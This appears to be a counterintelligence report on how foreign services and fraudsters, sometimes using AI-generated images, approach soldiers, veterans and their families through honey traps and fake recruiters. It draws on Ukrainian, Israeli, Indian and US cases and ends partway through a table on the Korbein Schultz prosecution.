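# Synthetic impersonation of trusted people as an intelligence threat to service members and their families

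## Who is targeted, by whom and for what

Spies have long posed as someone else to win a soldier's confidence. Much of this now happens online, where an intelligence officer can write directly to a sailor, a veteran or a soldier's mother. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, voices and video on request, can supply part of the disguise, but a simple disguise can be enough. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer contacted Jinchao Wei, a machinist's mate on the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, over social media and posed as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Wei sold him information about US Navy ships for more than $12,000 and was later sentenced to 200 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. The department did not report any use of AI.

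Impersonation means posing as a real person, or as an invented one with a believable role, to win trust. The shipbuilding enthusiast in Wei's case was invented. Synthetic impersonation is impersonation in which AI generates some of the text, pictures, voice or video.

Both are forms of social engineering, which means getting people to give information, access or help by deceiving or pressuring them. The *social engineering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary includes narrower definitions, which cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and a broader one, which includes gaining someone's confidence to get sensitive information, access or money. A security officer using a narrow definition will watch for phishing but miss the sailor who counts ships for a friend.

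Elicitation is drawing out useful information through conversation that seems ordinary. It is harder to notice because no single question has to be improper. In *Foreign Adversary Targeting of United States Navy and Marine Corps Personnel* (2025), the Department of the Navy warned of strangers who ask only for opinions on US relations with Taiwan, the command climate, or how the service might run its operations better.

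### Who makes the approaches, and what they want

Only some warnings name the state behind an approach. In the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, blame China's military intelligence for a campaign of false job offers. In November 2025, Lt. Gen. Anthony Hale, the US Army's intelligence chief, sent a memo to more than a million soldiers and civilian staff about foreign spies posing as consulting firms, recruiters and think tanks. The memo, reported in Government Executive's *Foreign spies are targeting Army soldiers, civilians and families, official warns* (2025), did not identify a country.

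The person messaging the target is often a proxy rather than an intelligence officer. Canadian officials say proxies pick out and research the targets. According to the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), in one Ukrainian case of January 2026 a woman working for the FSB, Russia's security service, ran the fake dating account that lured a soldier to a man with a knife. Pressorg24's *Враг активизировался с "медовыми ловушками" в попытках покушений на военных* (2026) reprints the SSU's statement in Russian.

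The most obvious aim is information, which does not have to be secret. A June 2024 Army message, which Government Executive also described, listed battle plans, contracts and research among what foreign intelligence services look for.

A second aim is access to accounts and devices. The Ukrinform column *Чужий у формі свого* (2026) describes emails sent to Ukrainian state bodies, hospitals and companies in March 2026. The emails appeared to come from the government's computer emergency team and offered a program to strengthen the recipients' defences, but the program gave the senders remote control of the computer. The next month, the Department of the Navy's *Threat Awareness and Cyber Hygiene Recommendations During Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reported a similar tactic against sailors and their families, in a campaign of social media contacts and spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored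 to one recipient). The senders wanted to get people to open malicious files and to influence them psychologically.

Recruitment goes further by turning the target into a continuing source or an agent who carries out tasks. In Ukraine those tasks include arson, sabotage and terrorist attacks, according to the SSU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*.

Intimidation does not require the target to reply. The Department of the Navy's *Epic Vigilance* (2026) describes threats and harassment against personnel and their families over social media, often along with doxing (publishing personal details). It also asks sailors to report accounts that impersonate their shipmates.

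The SSU has warned of honey traps intended to kill soldiers. Honey traps are romantic or sexual approaches used to gain information, leverage or physical access. Pitsuriak reported in *Russians lure Ukrainian soldiers to fake meetings for murder* that the SSU had counted more than 50 prevented cases since the start of 2026. The usual weapon is a homemade bomb. In Lviv, according to the SSU, people using fake female accounts separately invited two soldiers to places where Russian services planned to blow them up by remote control. Soldiers can fall victim to such a plot without revealing any information, because the attacker only needs them to turn up at the agreed place and time.

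### Why junior people, veterans and relatives have value

A machinist's mate knows which machinery is broken, even if he does not know the fleet's war plans. Wei told his handler about faults on the Essex and other ships. Such facts are valuable when combined with other information. The Five Eyes bulletin says that collectors add unclassified details about policy, capabilities and installations to more sensitive reporting, and the Department of the Navy's *Operations Security Awareness Month* (2026) tells commanders that adversaries watch "daily, seemingly insignificant activities" for the same purpose.

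*Information Environment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, describes a hypothetical attack scenario involving an aircraft carrier. News articles reported the carrier's deployment and crew size, press releases confirmed its port visits, and public websites tracked ships in real time. In online support groups, relatives of deployed sailors shared photographs, messages and accounts of visits to the port. In another group, the carrier's public affairs team posted promotions with sailors' ranks and pictures. With this information, a stranger could link a sailor to a family, perhaps to a house, and project the ship's route. GAO investigators had found these kinds of information online or taken them from other published reports, and Pentagon security officials judged the scenario realistic. The officials also said they had seen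 adversaries target family members during deployments.

Relatives are therefore useful sources on both a service member's movements and mood. They know when the service member left, when the messages stopped and when the homecoming is. Hale warned in the memo that adversaries look online for people who express dissatisfaction or money worries, and a spouse's complaint about late pay reveals such worries as well as the soldier's own would. Relatives can also be targets themselves, since Canadian officials say that foreign services try to recruit the friends and family of people in sensitive jobs.

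A memo from Air Force investigators, covered in The Debrief's *Foreign Spies May Be Targeting DoD Personnel with Fake Jobs*, lists veterans among the targets. The likely reasons are that they remember how the military works, they know people who still serve, many are looking for a job, and they may no longer have a security officer to ask about an odd message.

### How an approach unfolds

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides synthetic impersonation into eight stages, from reconnaissance to the exploitation of a victim who has already complied. The model centres on what Ashraf calls decision compression, in which the attacker shortens the time the victim has to check. This suits a fraud that is finished in an afternoon. Recruitment takes longer (Wei's contact with his handler lasted 18 months), and a simpler sequence of six stages fits it better: choosing a target, first contact,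 building trust, moving to a private channel, the request, and escalation.

Choosing a target leaves the least trace. The recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin post job advertisements and rank the résumés they receive by likely access to sensitive information. A unit cannot see this happening, but it can look up what a stranger would find about its own people. It may also notice the approaches that follow, for instance when several people in one section get similar connection requests within two weeks.

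First contact tends to be unremarkable. The Navy's 2025 notice describes seemingly harmless questions that build rapport and reveal whether the person is in the military; the sender usually seems to be in the United States or a friendly country. The warning sign is a stranger's interest in whether someone serves. Mutual friends are poor reassurance, because recruiters collect them to make a profile look genuine.

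While trust is building, the evidence is more in the conversation than in the profile. Payment out of proportion to the work is a good warning sign. The Army's 2024 message gave the example of $1,000 for a two-page paper. A friend may be the person best placed to notice. Eight days after first contact, Wei told another sailor that a man interested in ship maintenance cycles wanted him to walk the pier every day and note which ships were docked, for $500. Wei said it was quite obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact, which was sensible advice for Wei but would not have alerted the Navy. Wei carried on even though he had seen through the false identity within days, which shows that such an identity only has to start the conversation.

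The next day he moved the conversation to a different encrypted app. Recruiters typically propose such a move themselves and call the new platform more secure. Many honest people also change apps, so the suggestion is only weak evidence of recruitment. But after the move, neither the first platform nor its other users can see the rest of the conversation, so a defender's last easy chance to ask questions is before it happens.

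The contact stays vague until the request, which names a ship, a date, a building, a login code or a meeting place. The order of the stages varies; in Wei's case, the request came before the change of app.

Escalation is the last stage and leaves the most evidence. The handler gradually moves from asking for opinions to asking for documents, and the money comes from an account in the name of someone the recruit has never met. Wei's handler gave him a new phone and computer, asked him to delete messages, and offered him and his mother a trip to China, while Wei copied thousands of pages from restricted Navy systems. Colleagues or system administrators can see signs such as a second phone, unexplained income and an interest in files outside the person's own job.

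Many approaches skip stages. A single spear-phishing email can make first contact, build trust and make a request, and an attacker who wants to kill a soldier does not need the escalation stage.

### Telling an intelligence approach from ordinary fraud

Many ordinary criminals also use AI to target soldiers and their families, so a synthetic face does not indicate that a foreign intelligence service is involved. *That's not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) reported advocates' alarm at how easily criminals fabricate faces and voices to cheat troops and veterans.

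A better test is what the other person asks for. A fraudster wants money or something that quickly becomes money, such as card details. An intelligence service wants the target to share facts about units, people or places, give access to an account or building, carry out a task, or go to a particular place. Payment also helps distinguish them, because a fraudster takes money from the target, while a recruiter usually pays the target.

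In Ukraine, both fraudsters and Russian services pose as the SSU, but they ask for different things. In a scheme the SSU treats as plain fraud, the impostor sends a fake summons for questioning and then demands money to drop the matter. UNN's *New tactics of the Russian special services* describes how Russian services set up accounts with SSU symbols, send forged certificates and ask civilians, especially displaced people, where Ukrainian forces are deployed. In a variant that the SSU reported, the false officer tells people to commit crimes, supposedly in the interests of the Ukrainian state.

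The test does not work before a request has been made. This is a problem for relatives of Ukrainian prisoners of war. The SSU warns that Russian intelligence tries to recruit them. In some cases, the perpetrators demand money and make unfounded promises to secure a prisoner's release. A mother who gets a message about her captured son cannot tell at first whether the sender wants to recruit her or take her money, and she may reveal a good deal before she finds out. The SSU therefore tells families to refuse both kinds of request.

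Even a request for money can mislead. The Navy's 2025 notice says that foreign intelligence services use fake websites and phishing to capture personnel's financial data and logins, keep long-term access to the accounts, and search them for vulnerabilities. Such a service is presumably more interested in a sailor's debts than his savings. The test is therefore useful for deciding who should handle a report and how fast, but it is a bad way to decide whether to report. Counterintelligence staff may want to hear about a stolen bank login even when the bank has refunded the loss.

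### Three labels for the evidence

Whether an approach happened and whether AI played a part in it are separate questions, and public accounts often answer only the first. Three labels keep the answers apart in the cases that follow:

- Synthetic media confirmed: police, a court or a technical examiner has assessed the evidence and publicly concluded that AI generated some of it.
- Synthetic media alleged: an official, a journalist or a victim says so, without published evidence that others could check.
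- Synthetic media not reported: the public account does not mention AI.

Ashraf's coding scheme grades AI use as confirmed, likely or alleged, but has no grade for reports that don't mention AI. Military warnings usually don't mention it. The Navy notices of February 2025, April 2026 and August 2026, for example, all describe impersonation or deceptive contact without referring to AI. AI may still have been used in these cases, since an agency may not have checked for it or may prefer not to disclose what it found.

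Ashraf's example of a confirmed case is a January 2024 fraud in which a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like familiar colleagues and transferred about HK$200 million. He rates the AI use as confirmed based on the police assessment.

One example of an "alleged" case comes from Mukhina (2026), who reports in *Fast kill but also long game* that Russia uses AI-generated women to lure Ukrainian soldiers. The scheme has killed six soldiers by the SSU's count, but fake profiles are only one of its three versions, so that figure does not show how many were deceived by a generated face. The SSU's August 2026 warning on the same subject is labelled "not reported" because it describes agents with fake accounts but does not mention AI. Wei's case is also labelled "not reported", even though a jury convicted him after a five-day trial, because the label applies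 only to the claim about AI.

### The bias in public cases

Every case available for study is one that somebody caught and an agency chose to publish. At Wei's sentencing, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that not everything the bureau does against China's intelligence services can be made public. The Five Eyes bulletin lists criminal prosecutions, job losses and revoked security clearances as outcomes for people who took the false jobs. Of these, only prosecutions reliably leave a public record, and they are rare. Before Wei's case, federal prosecutors in San Diego, homeport of the Pacific Fleet, had never used the espionage statute under which they charged Wei.

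Governments choose which cases to publish according to their interests. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security released three cases in November 2026 in which foreign agents used romance, part-time jobs and invented pleas for help. In one, a woman who said she had dreamed of becoming a pilot got nearly 100 photographs of a military installation from a man who lived nearby. Beijing publicizes approaches to people in China and Washington those to Americans, but neither publishes the approaches its own officers make. The SSU's figure of more than 50 prevented killings comes from a service at war that wants soldiers to be careful, and there is no matching figure for how many soldiers received such invitations or ignored them.

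The published record probably overrepresents long relationships with payments and saved messages, because those make good evidence in court, and misses more of the cases where a handler got one useful answer and vanished. It is good evidence that a kind of approach exists and of how it works, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely a particular sailor is to meet one. A commander would get a better estimate from the unit's own reports, provided that people also report the approaches they turned down.

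## Recognising romantic approaches and honey traps

An online honey trap begins like ordinary online dating, with a message, some photographs and weeks of conversation. The attacker may then use the relationship to gather intelligence or to blackmail the target. In one case from eastern Ukraine, a 23-year-old man was looking for a girlfriend on dating sites when a woman working for the FSB contacted him. According to the SSU, she later sent him on walks around Pokrovsk to find out where Ukrainian troops were. UNN's *SBU warns of increased recruitment of Ukrainians by Russian special services* describes a blackmail scheme in which accounts in women's names are used to draw personal details out of Ukrainian men. A second person then contacts the man, claims to be an SSU officer and accuses him of collaborating with Russia, citing the chat as proof.

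A romance scam opens the same way as an intelligence approach, but the fraudster wants money. The SSU and police closed a call centre in Sumy that targeted soldiers, where fraudsters posed as people the victims had grown close to online and adapted their methods to each victim's age and means. The direction in which money flows and the other person's willingness to meet both help to tell the two apart. A fraudster puts off meeting because his income ends once the victim sees who he really is. Someone who wants to kill a soldier presses for a meeting or sends a present. Willingness to meet does not help to identify a spy who only wants information, since he can put off a meeting for as long as a fraudster can.

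A honey trap may involve several people. The Insider's *Ukrainian police are investigating 44 cases involving Russian agents recruiting Ukrainian girls* (2026) describes a killing in Kharkiv. According to police, a handler recruited a 15-year-old girl on Telegram and took photographs and personal details from her. He joined a dating channel under her name, wrote to the men there himself and chose a soldier as the victim. The girl and a 17-year-old friend then went to meet the soldier. The photographs showed the same girl who came to the meeting, so checking her face would not have exposed the plot.

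### Ukraine's warning of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 the SSU warned that its military counterintelligence branch had recorded a significant rise in Russian attempts to kill soldiers through online dating, and said that more than 50 attempts had been prevented in 2026. Agents with fake accounts looked for soldiers on dating sites and in themed chat rooms on messaging apps, offered them intimacy, and invited them to a place the killers had chosen.

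In the January attack in Zaporizhzhia, a supposed girl from a dating website asked a soldier to meet her in an industrial part of the city. A man in a balaclava came instead and stabbed him six times from behind. The soldier survived, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses old KGB trick to get rid of Ukrainian soldiers* (2026). The SSU arrested the attacker and identified the woman behind the messages. The meeting place was probably the soldier's best warning, because few people suggest an industrial area for a first date.

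A romantic approach can put a service member in danger even before the date. Euromaidan Press' *One Telegram message promised romantic date for Ukrainian soldier* describes how two agents used Telegram to offer a soldier in Dnipro a meeting with the "sister of a fellow soldier". She asked him to pick up her brother's belongings from a friend on the way, and the friend handed him a bag of explosives. The agents tried to set it off remotely but failed.

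An agent can poison a soldier without ever meeting him. One agent sent a soldier a bottle containing a lethal dose of methadone and suggested that he drink it during a video call, but the SSU intercepted the parcel. In the Kharkiv region, a woman posing as a volunteer gave a soldier poisoned food and medicine; the SSU arrested her in March 2025. Meduza's *Ukrainian police suspect that some of the 44 soldiers who died* (2026) summarises a variant that police described to journalists in December 2026. The sender passes the drug off as multivitamins from volunteers and asks the soldier to take them on camera, supposedly because the volunteers need proof.

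It is unclear what the SSU counts as a prevented attempt. The agency has described only a handful in public, and in the Zaporizhzhia case the attacker had already stabbed the soldier six times.

### The case of Mykyta Orlykivskyi

*Russian spy 'honeytraps' lure Ukrainian soldiers to their deaths* (Clover, 2026) reconstructs the killing of Mykyta Orlykivskyi, a 23-year-old soldier, from the accounts of his aunt, Tetiana Apalko, and police. In spring 2026 a woman wrote to him on Telegram. She said she had seen a Mykyta from Zhytomyr on a dating app and asked if he was the same man. He was not on any dating app, but he answered. When the conversation turned to whether he was a soldier, he sent a photograph of himself in uniform, taken in a forest during training in Britain. She replied with AI-edited pictures of herself embracing him in the same forest.

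Apalko's nephew and the woman talked by message and video for two months, often about animals and cooking. She said she was 30 and lived in Kharkiv, that shelling had hit her flat, and that her brother was fighting for Ukraine. Apalko saw some of the calls and had no doubt that the woman was real, though the woman always sat in front of the same white wall. Apalko thought the relationship was good for her nephew and once suggested that the woman come and live with the family. Relatives who watch only for distress or secrecy would have noticed nothing wrong.

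At the end of May the couple arranged to meet. On the day, the woman cancelled, blaming a problem with her documents, and promised a present instead, which was poisoned whisky. He is thought to have drunk it on 3 June, at about the time she video-called him, and he died. Detectives believe that a 19-year-old man in Poltava, recruited on Telegram, poisoned the bottle and posted it for 5,000 hryvnia (about £80). Investigators told Apalko that the woman was probably a prison inmate in Russian-occupied Donetsk region, but police could not confirm this.

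The edited photographs count as "synthetic media alleged" because Clover reports them without a published technical examination. They may have charmed Orlykivskyi, but the woman on the screen convinced his aunt, and nobody has suggested that the woman was AI-generated.

### Why the Ukrainian death counts differ

The published counts are far apart:

- In June 2026 the head of the National Police, Ivan Vyhivskyi, spoke of six contract killings arranged through Telegram, one of which police had prevented, according to *Russia is recruiting girls to kill soldiers* (2026).
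- In September the SSU's spokesman, Artem Dekhtiarenko, said that Russian services had succeeded six times, in remarks reported by Ukrinform.
- By mid-November prosecutors had counted 23 fatal poisonings of military personnel since January, as Bulavin (2026), in *Teenage girls recruited to poison Ukrainian soldiers*, reported.
- On 4 December the police figure was 44 deaths in 40 investigations.

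The last increase probably does not mean the killings nearly doubled in under three weeks. Viktor Luhovyi, the senior police investigator who gave the December figures, stressed that not all 44 deaths were deliberate killings. The Insider's headline ties all the cases to Russian agents, but Meduza, drawing on the same interview, says police suspect Russian intelligence in only some of them. Luhovyi said police had identified Russian nationals who gave the orders in two cases. The FSB was not immediately available to comment when the police chief made his accusations in June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine police chief says Russia recruits young women to kill Ukrainian servicemen* (2026). Russia accuses Kyiv of recruiting Russians for bombings. Clover also mentions Ukrainians who pose as women on dating apps to get Russian soldiers to reveal their positions.

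Most of the people detained over the poisonings are girls aged 14 to 19. Recruiters find them through Telegram channels for dating, quick money or drugs, and some make the girls fall in love with them first. A girl who is used in a honey trap may therefore be the victim of one herself. *Ukrainian woman seeks love on Telegram and finds a handler instead* (Stanovych, 2026) describes a 21-year-old who went looking for a partner and, on 24 November, poisoned a former border guard on a handler's instructions. Investigators have not said who the handler works for.

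Dekhtiarenko described three versions of the scheme. In one, AI generates pictures of a woman that are hard to tell from real ones without close analysis. In another, real women in Russian-occupied territory talk to the targets. The third uses women in territory that Kyiv controls, and he said it was the rarest. The poisoning suspects whom police have described belong mostly to this third group, presumably because the poisoner has to meet the target in person. The most common version is therefore not necessarily the deadliest, and a unit that trained only against fake profiles would overlook the threat from real people who meet their targets.

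He also said that some conversations had lasted for months, although the attackers prefer quick results. When asked why anyone would spend so long on killing one soldier, he said Russia wanted to spread panic and make the situation look out of control.

### Cases from Israel, India and the United States

In February 2020 the Israeli military said that Hamas operators posing as young women on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram had flirted with dozens of soldiers and infected their phones. After some conversation, the operators sent a link to an app for exchanging pictures. The app gave them access to the phone's location, contacts and photographs, and let them record through it. They claimed to be immigrants or to have hearing difficulties, which excused their poor Hebrew and their reluctance to talk on the phone. The military said it had discovered the operation months earlier and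 monitored it. It also said it knew of no significant loss of information, though outsiders cannot check this.

Indian officials blame Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) for a long series of honey traps. The Week's *The virtual Juliet* (2026) reports that Delhi police arrested an Air Force wing commander under the Official Secrets Act on 31 May 2026. Police sources say he gave classified documents to a woman he knew through social media. *IAF Wing Commander honey-trapped by female Pakistani handler* (2026) reports that they also accuse him of installing data-stealing software on a colleague's phone. If that is true, the colleague's phone was compromised even though the colleague had never replied to a stranger. The Air Force says it already had the officer under surveillance and handed him over.

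More arrests followed in October. The New Indian Express' *Navy sailor held for allegedly leaking classified data to Pakistani operative* (2026) reports that a sailor's online contact wanted information on strategic naval assets and fleet movements. In Punjab, police arrested a couple who lived near the border and accused them of running a honey trap to learn about Army deployments. Nanjappa's *ISI's new spy game* (2026) reports that the wife had allegedly posed as a police officer. The targets vary widely in rank, and Hindustan Times' *From Navy sailors to a DRDO scientist* (2026) includes a scientist at India's defence research organisation. Unnamed sources told Ranjan (2026), in *Pakistan-linked ‘honey-trap networks’ target Agniveers as agencies step up watch*, that the networks were after young short-service recruits at sensitive posts. Much of this comes from police sources and anonymous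 officials, so it shows what investigators allege but gives little indication of what a court would accept.

The American case has stronger evidence of what the target did but weaker evidence of who was behind it. In 2025 a retired Army lieutenant colonel who worked at US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, pleaded guilty to conspiring to send secrets to a supposed woman from a dating site. She called him "Beloved Dave" and asked what US intelligence knew about the war in Ukraine (Slayton, 2026, *‘Are you a spy?’ Army warns against falling for a honeypot*). According to the indictment, the messages ran from February to April 2022, and she claimed to live in Ukraine. From someone under bombardment, such questions would have sounded like fear or curiosity. The charges did not identify which intelligence service, if any, she worked for.

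| Cases | Platform | Number reached | What the attackers wanted or got | Who attributed it | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2026 | Dating sites, Telegram and other chat apps | More than 50 attempts prevented; six killings by September | Soldiers' deaths | SSU, to Russian services | Alleged for some profiles and for Orlykivskyi's photographs; otherwise not reported |
| Israel, announced 2020 | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Telegram | Dozens of infected phones | Control of phones and their data | Israeli military, to Hamas | Not reported |
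| India, arrests in May and October 2026 | Social media | Individual arrests, no reliable total | Allegedly documents, fleet movements and Army deployments | Indian police and officials, to Pakistan | Not reported |
| United States, 2022 | Dating site | One man | Classified information on the war in Ukraine | US prosecutors, to no named service | Not reported |

None of these cases is labelled "synthetic media confirmed". The Israeli and American ones date from before good image generators were widely available, so those attackers got as far as they did with ordinary photographs and patient conversation.

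### What a video call proves now

People who date online have long asked for a video call, because someone using stolen photographs could not appear with the right face. The Hamas operators claimed to have hearing problems to avoid such calls. People also commonly searched for the photographs online to see whether they belonged to somebody else.

Searching for the original of a generated photograph fails because there isn't one. Generators can also produce any number of pictures of the same invented person at home, at work or, as in Orlykivskyi's case, beside the target. Looking for mistakes in the pictures is of limited use. For Valentine's Day 2026, US Army Counterintelligence Command posted a picture of a soldier and a woman in a bar, with a warning about strangers who are "way too cute to be talking to me". Slayton pointed out that the picture was AI-generated and had the flag on the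 wrong arm of the uniform. A soldier might spot an error like that, but it wouldn't appear in a plain portrait with no uniform.

Live face-swapping software replaces a caller's face during the conversation, so a video call is not a reliable way to check who someone is. In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance fraud worth about $46 million, in which the fraudsters used live face-swapping when victims asked to see them. An intelligence service could presumably do the same, although none of the military cases above includes a confirmed live face swap.

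Attackers often don't need face-swapping. The woman who called Orlykivskyi seems to have used her own face, and the girl in Kharkiv came in person. Before face-swapping, a video call could show that a live person matched the photographs, but not her name, her location or who had told her to call. Face-swapping removes that one assurance, which was already of little use because attackers hired real women.

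Repeated excuses to avoid a call should raise a soldier's suspicion, because most honest people who have flirted for a month will agree to one. A completed call, however, should hardly lower that suspicion. Months of messages, like those Dekhtiarenko described, are also poor reassurance. Writing them takes up somebody's working time, but software may now do much of that work. Researchers tested this possibility in a week-long experiment, covered under cost and scale.

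In several of the Ukrainian cases, the attacker used the camera to check on the target. A photograph in uniform confirmed that Orlykivskyi was a soldier, and a video call can confirm that a man has swallowed what the sender gave him. Soldiers learn to ask whether the other person is real, but they should also notice when they are giving that person proof about themselves.

### Warning signs, and how often innocent people show them

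Most of the signs in official warnings also appear in ordinary dating. People ask what their date does for a living, prefer a private app and cancel at short notice. In wartime Kharkiv a damaged flat and missing papers are believable reasons to cancel. There is no reliable count of how often honest contacts show each sign, so the right-hand column below is a judgement.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Among innocent contacts |
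|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the target serves, or likes a picture in uniform | Orlykivskyi | Very common |
| Suggests a different messaging app | Recruitment approaches generally | Very common |
| Keeps postponing a meeting | Orlykivskyi | Common |
| Gives a false account of how they found the target | Orlykivskyi | Uncommon |
| Returns to positions, ship movements or what the target sees at work | Pokrovsk, India, Strategic Command | Uncommon once the questions become specific |
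| Sends an unfamiliar app for sharing pictures | Israel | Rare |
| Insists on an isolated place for a first meeting | Zaporizhzhia | Rare |
| Asks the target to collect a bag from a third person | Dnipro | Very rare before a first date |
| Wants the target to eat, drink or take something on camera | Intercepted parcel, "multivitamins" | Very rare, except for a shared drink on a call |
| A supposed official raises the relationship and makes demands | SSU impostors | Very rare |

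An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the members of a large garrison make 100,000 dating contacts online, of which 100 are hostile. If 90 of the hostile contacts and half of the innocent ones suggest changing apps, about 50,000 contacts show this sign and only one in 556 of them is hostile. Suppose also that 20 of the hostile contacts and one in 10,000 of the innocent ones ask the soldier to collect a bag from a stranger. About 30 contacts then make this request, and 20 of them are hostile. The second sign is far stronger evidence, but a unit that relied on it alone would miss the other 80 hostile contacts.

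Because these signs are common, it makes sense to take simple precautions with everyone. A soldier can choose a busy public place, travel there by his own route, buy his own drinks and keep them in sight, and tell a friend whom he is meeting and where. Telling a friend is easy to neglect. Bulavin describes a 21-year-old officer who bought flowers and went to meet a girl in a rented flat in Kyiv on 1 October 2026. His mother knew that he had a date but not with whom, and the military telephoned her before dawn to say that he was dead. Messages on his phone helped investigators find a 16-year-old girl, whom they suspect of poisoning his drink.

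The rare signs call for a firmer rule: the soldier should stop, keep the messages and report the contact before replying again. The soldier does not have to decide whether the other person is a spy, a fraudster or just strange. Reporting at this point does little harm to an honest partner if the unit handles it without humiliating anyone, as the section on training and reports discusses. Units should apply the rule whenever the request is made, however long the relationship has lasted, since Orlykivskyi had known the woman for two months when the bottle arrived.

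## Recognising fake recruiters and consultancies

A recruiter can ask which ship a sailor serves on without arousing suspicion, because employers need to know where an applicant has worked. Intelligence services take advantage of this by setting up cover companies, which are fake or front businesses that offer jobs or consulting work while hiding the service's involvement.

*Safeguarding Our Secrets* gives the fullest public account of the method, from the job advertisement to the payment. The domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including the FBI and MI5, issued the bulletin on 3 June 2026.

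### From advertisement to payment

The recruiters advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They pose as staff of a consultancy, think tank or human resources firm and claim to be outside China. The Government of Canada published the bulletin with its own checklist of warning signs. Two of the more telling signs are an "expert" post that requires little experience and extra pay for "non-public information".

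Next, the recruiters rank the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. A military CV makes this easy, since it usually lists postings, equipment and courses, and sometimes a security clearance. Applicants who hear nothing more have still given a foreign intelligence service their contact details and career history.

Fake recruiters hold any interviews online. The interviewer may ask about contacts in government and, if the applicant is in the military, about their role, their unit's activities, and their home base or ship. A real employer would also ask about the role but has little use for a unit's current activities.

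The candidate then writes a trial report, for example on defence in the Indo-Pacific or on international trade. The report itself can be harmless. Lisenbee, a US Air Force officer, points out in *Covert Connections* that writing a short report is legal in many Western countries if it reveals nothing confidential. The recruiter probably cares less about the report than about how much the candidate knows and whether they will take money from a stranger.

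The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information for further reports. Because the client is unnamed, the recruiter can keep pressing while blaming someone else for the demands. At some point the conversation moves to an encrypted app. Recruits get between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often through online payment services or in cryptocurrency, and may be offered more for more sensitive material. Canadian officials add that recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the recruit can plausibly deny having known. Soldiers therefore can't rely on hearing China mentioned as a warning sign.

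A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and said that the Five Eyes were themselves the world's largest intelligence network. Court records offer better evidence than the bulletin, which names no company or recruiter that would let readers check the attribution.

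### Why recruiters let targets apply

According to the Five Eyes agencies, recruiters are shifting from messaging people on LinkedIn to posting advertisements that draw targets to them. The Record reports thousands of these advertisements.

Advertising takes a fake recruiter less work than finding people with access, researching each of them and composing messages that most will ignore, because applicants describe themselves. Lisenbee cites a fake advertisement, placed by an agent of Chinese intelligence, that drew more than 400 CVs. About 90% came from US military and government personnel with security clearances, so one advertisement produced about 360 potential targets. German domestic intelligence said that more than 10,000 people in defence and government received approaches in 2017, but Lisenbee does not say how many replied, so the results of the two methods cannot be compared.

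A fake job advert also arouses less suspicion than a direct approach. Much security advice tells people to distrust strangers who contact them, but an applicant makes contact first and wants the job. Many people also hide a job search from their current employer, so colleagues are less likely to hear about it. A unit that watches for clusters of similar connection requests won't detect the advert, because the recruiter doesn't send any.

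Advertising is risky for the recruiter because investigators can read the advertisements too. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites of supposed consulting companies, and the sites now display a warning.

### The warnings of 2025

Official warnings about false recruiters were already frequent in 2025. That April, *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), listed signs of a false job offer. Speed is one of the more useful signs, because hiring and payment may take only a few weeks instead of several months. The list also includes urgency and flattery, but plenty of honest recruiters use both.

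Air Force investigators repeated the NCSC's warning. In *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees*, Brading quotes one of their analysts as saying that recruiters build credibility before they ask for anything secret. By the time the target becomes suspicious, the relationship already exists. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) similarly says that people often discover a recruiter is fake only after they have shared something they otherwise would not have.

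Lt. Gen. Hale's memo to the Army went out on 13 November 2025, the day after a 43-day government shutdown ended. Seck (2025) reports in *Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns* that the shutdown had put about 750,000 government employees on unpaid leave and made service members unsure of their pay. A commander could repeat the memo's warning whenever pay is late, jobs are under threat or a group of people is about to leave the service.

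Hale's warning also covered families. According to Government Executive, the Army's 2024 message had warned that relatives too might be offered good pay for writing short papers, or free trips to China, Hong Kong or Macao. A spouse looking for remote work might believe such an offer was genuine, and usually has no security officer to ask.

MI5's alert to Parliament the same month suggests that checking a recruiter is real may not be enough. It named two online profiles believed to belong to legitimate headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officers, according to the UK Government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*. If so, an applicant could verify the headhunter's name, face and career and still end up working for a spy. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said economists, think-tank consultants and government officials had received similar approaches, as reported in PBS's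 *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. The Chinese embassy in London dismissed the allegations as "pure fabrication".

### The prosecution of Korbein Schultz

Korbein Schultz was a US Army sergeant and intelligence analyst whose duties included training others to handle classified information. In May or June 2022, shortly after he received a top-secret clearance, someone posing as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work platform. Schultz had not answered an advertisement, so his case fits the older method. Most of the later steps closely match those in the bulletin.

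The dates in this table come from the indictment, Justice Department's *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024).

| Date | What the handler wanted | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2022 | Lessons from the war in Ukraine for defending Taiwan | $200 for a draft on 6 July |
| 12 July 2022 | Documents that were not open-source | Less for open-source material |
| 27 July 2022 | "Internal-only" material, after a document on a rocket artillery system | More promised |
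| 2 August 2022 | Exclusive information, preferably classified | $1,768 on 8 August |
| 4–8 August 2022 | A new phone and an account on a foreign messaging app | None mentioned |
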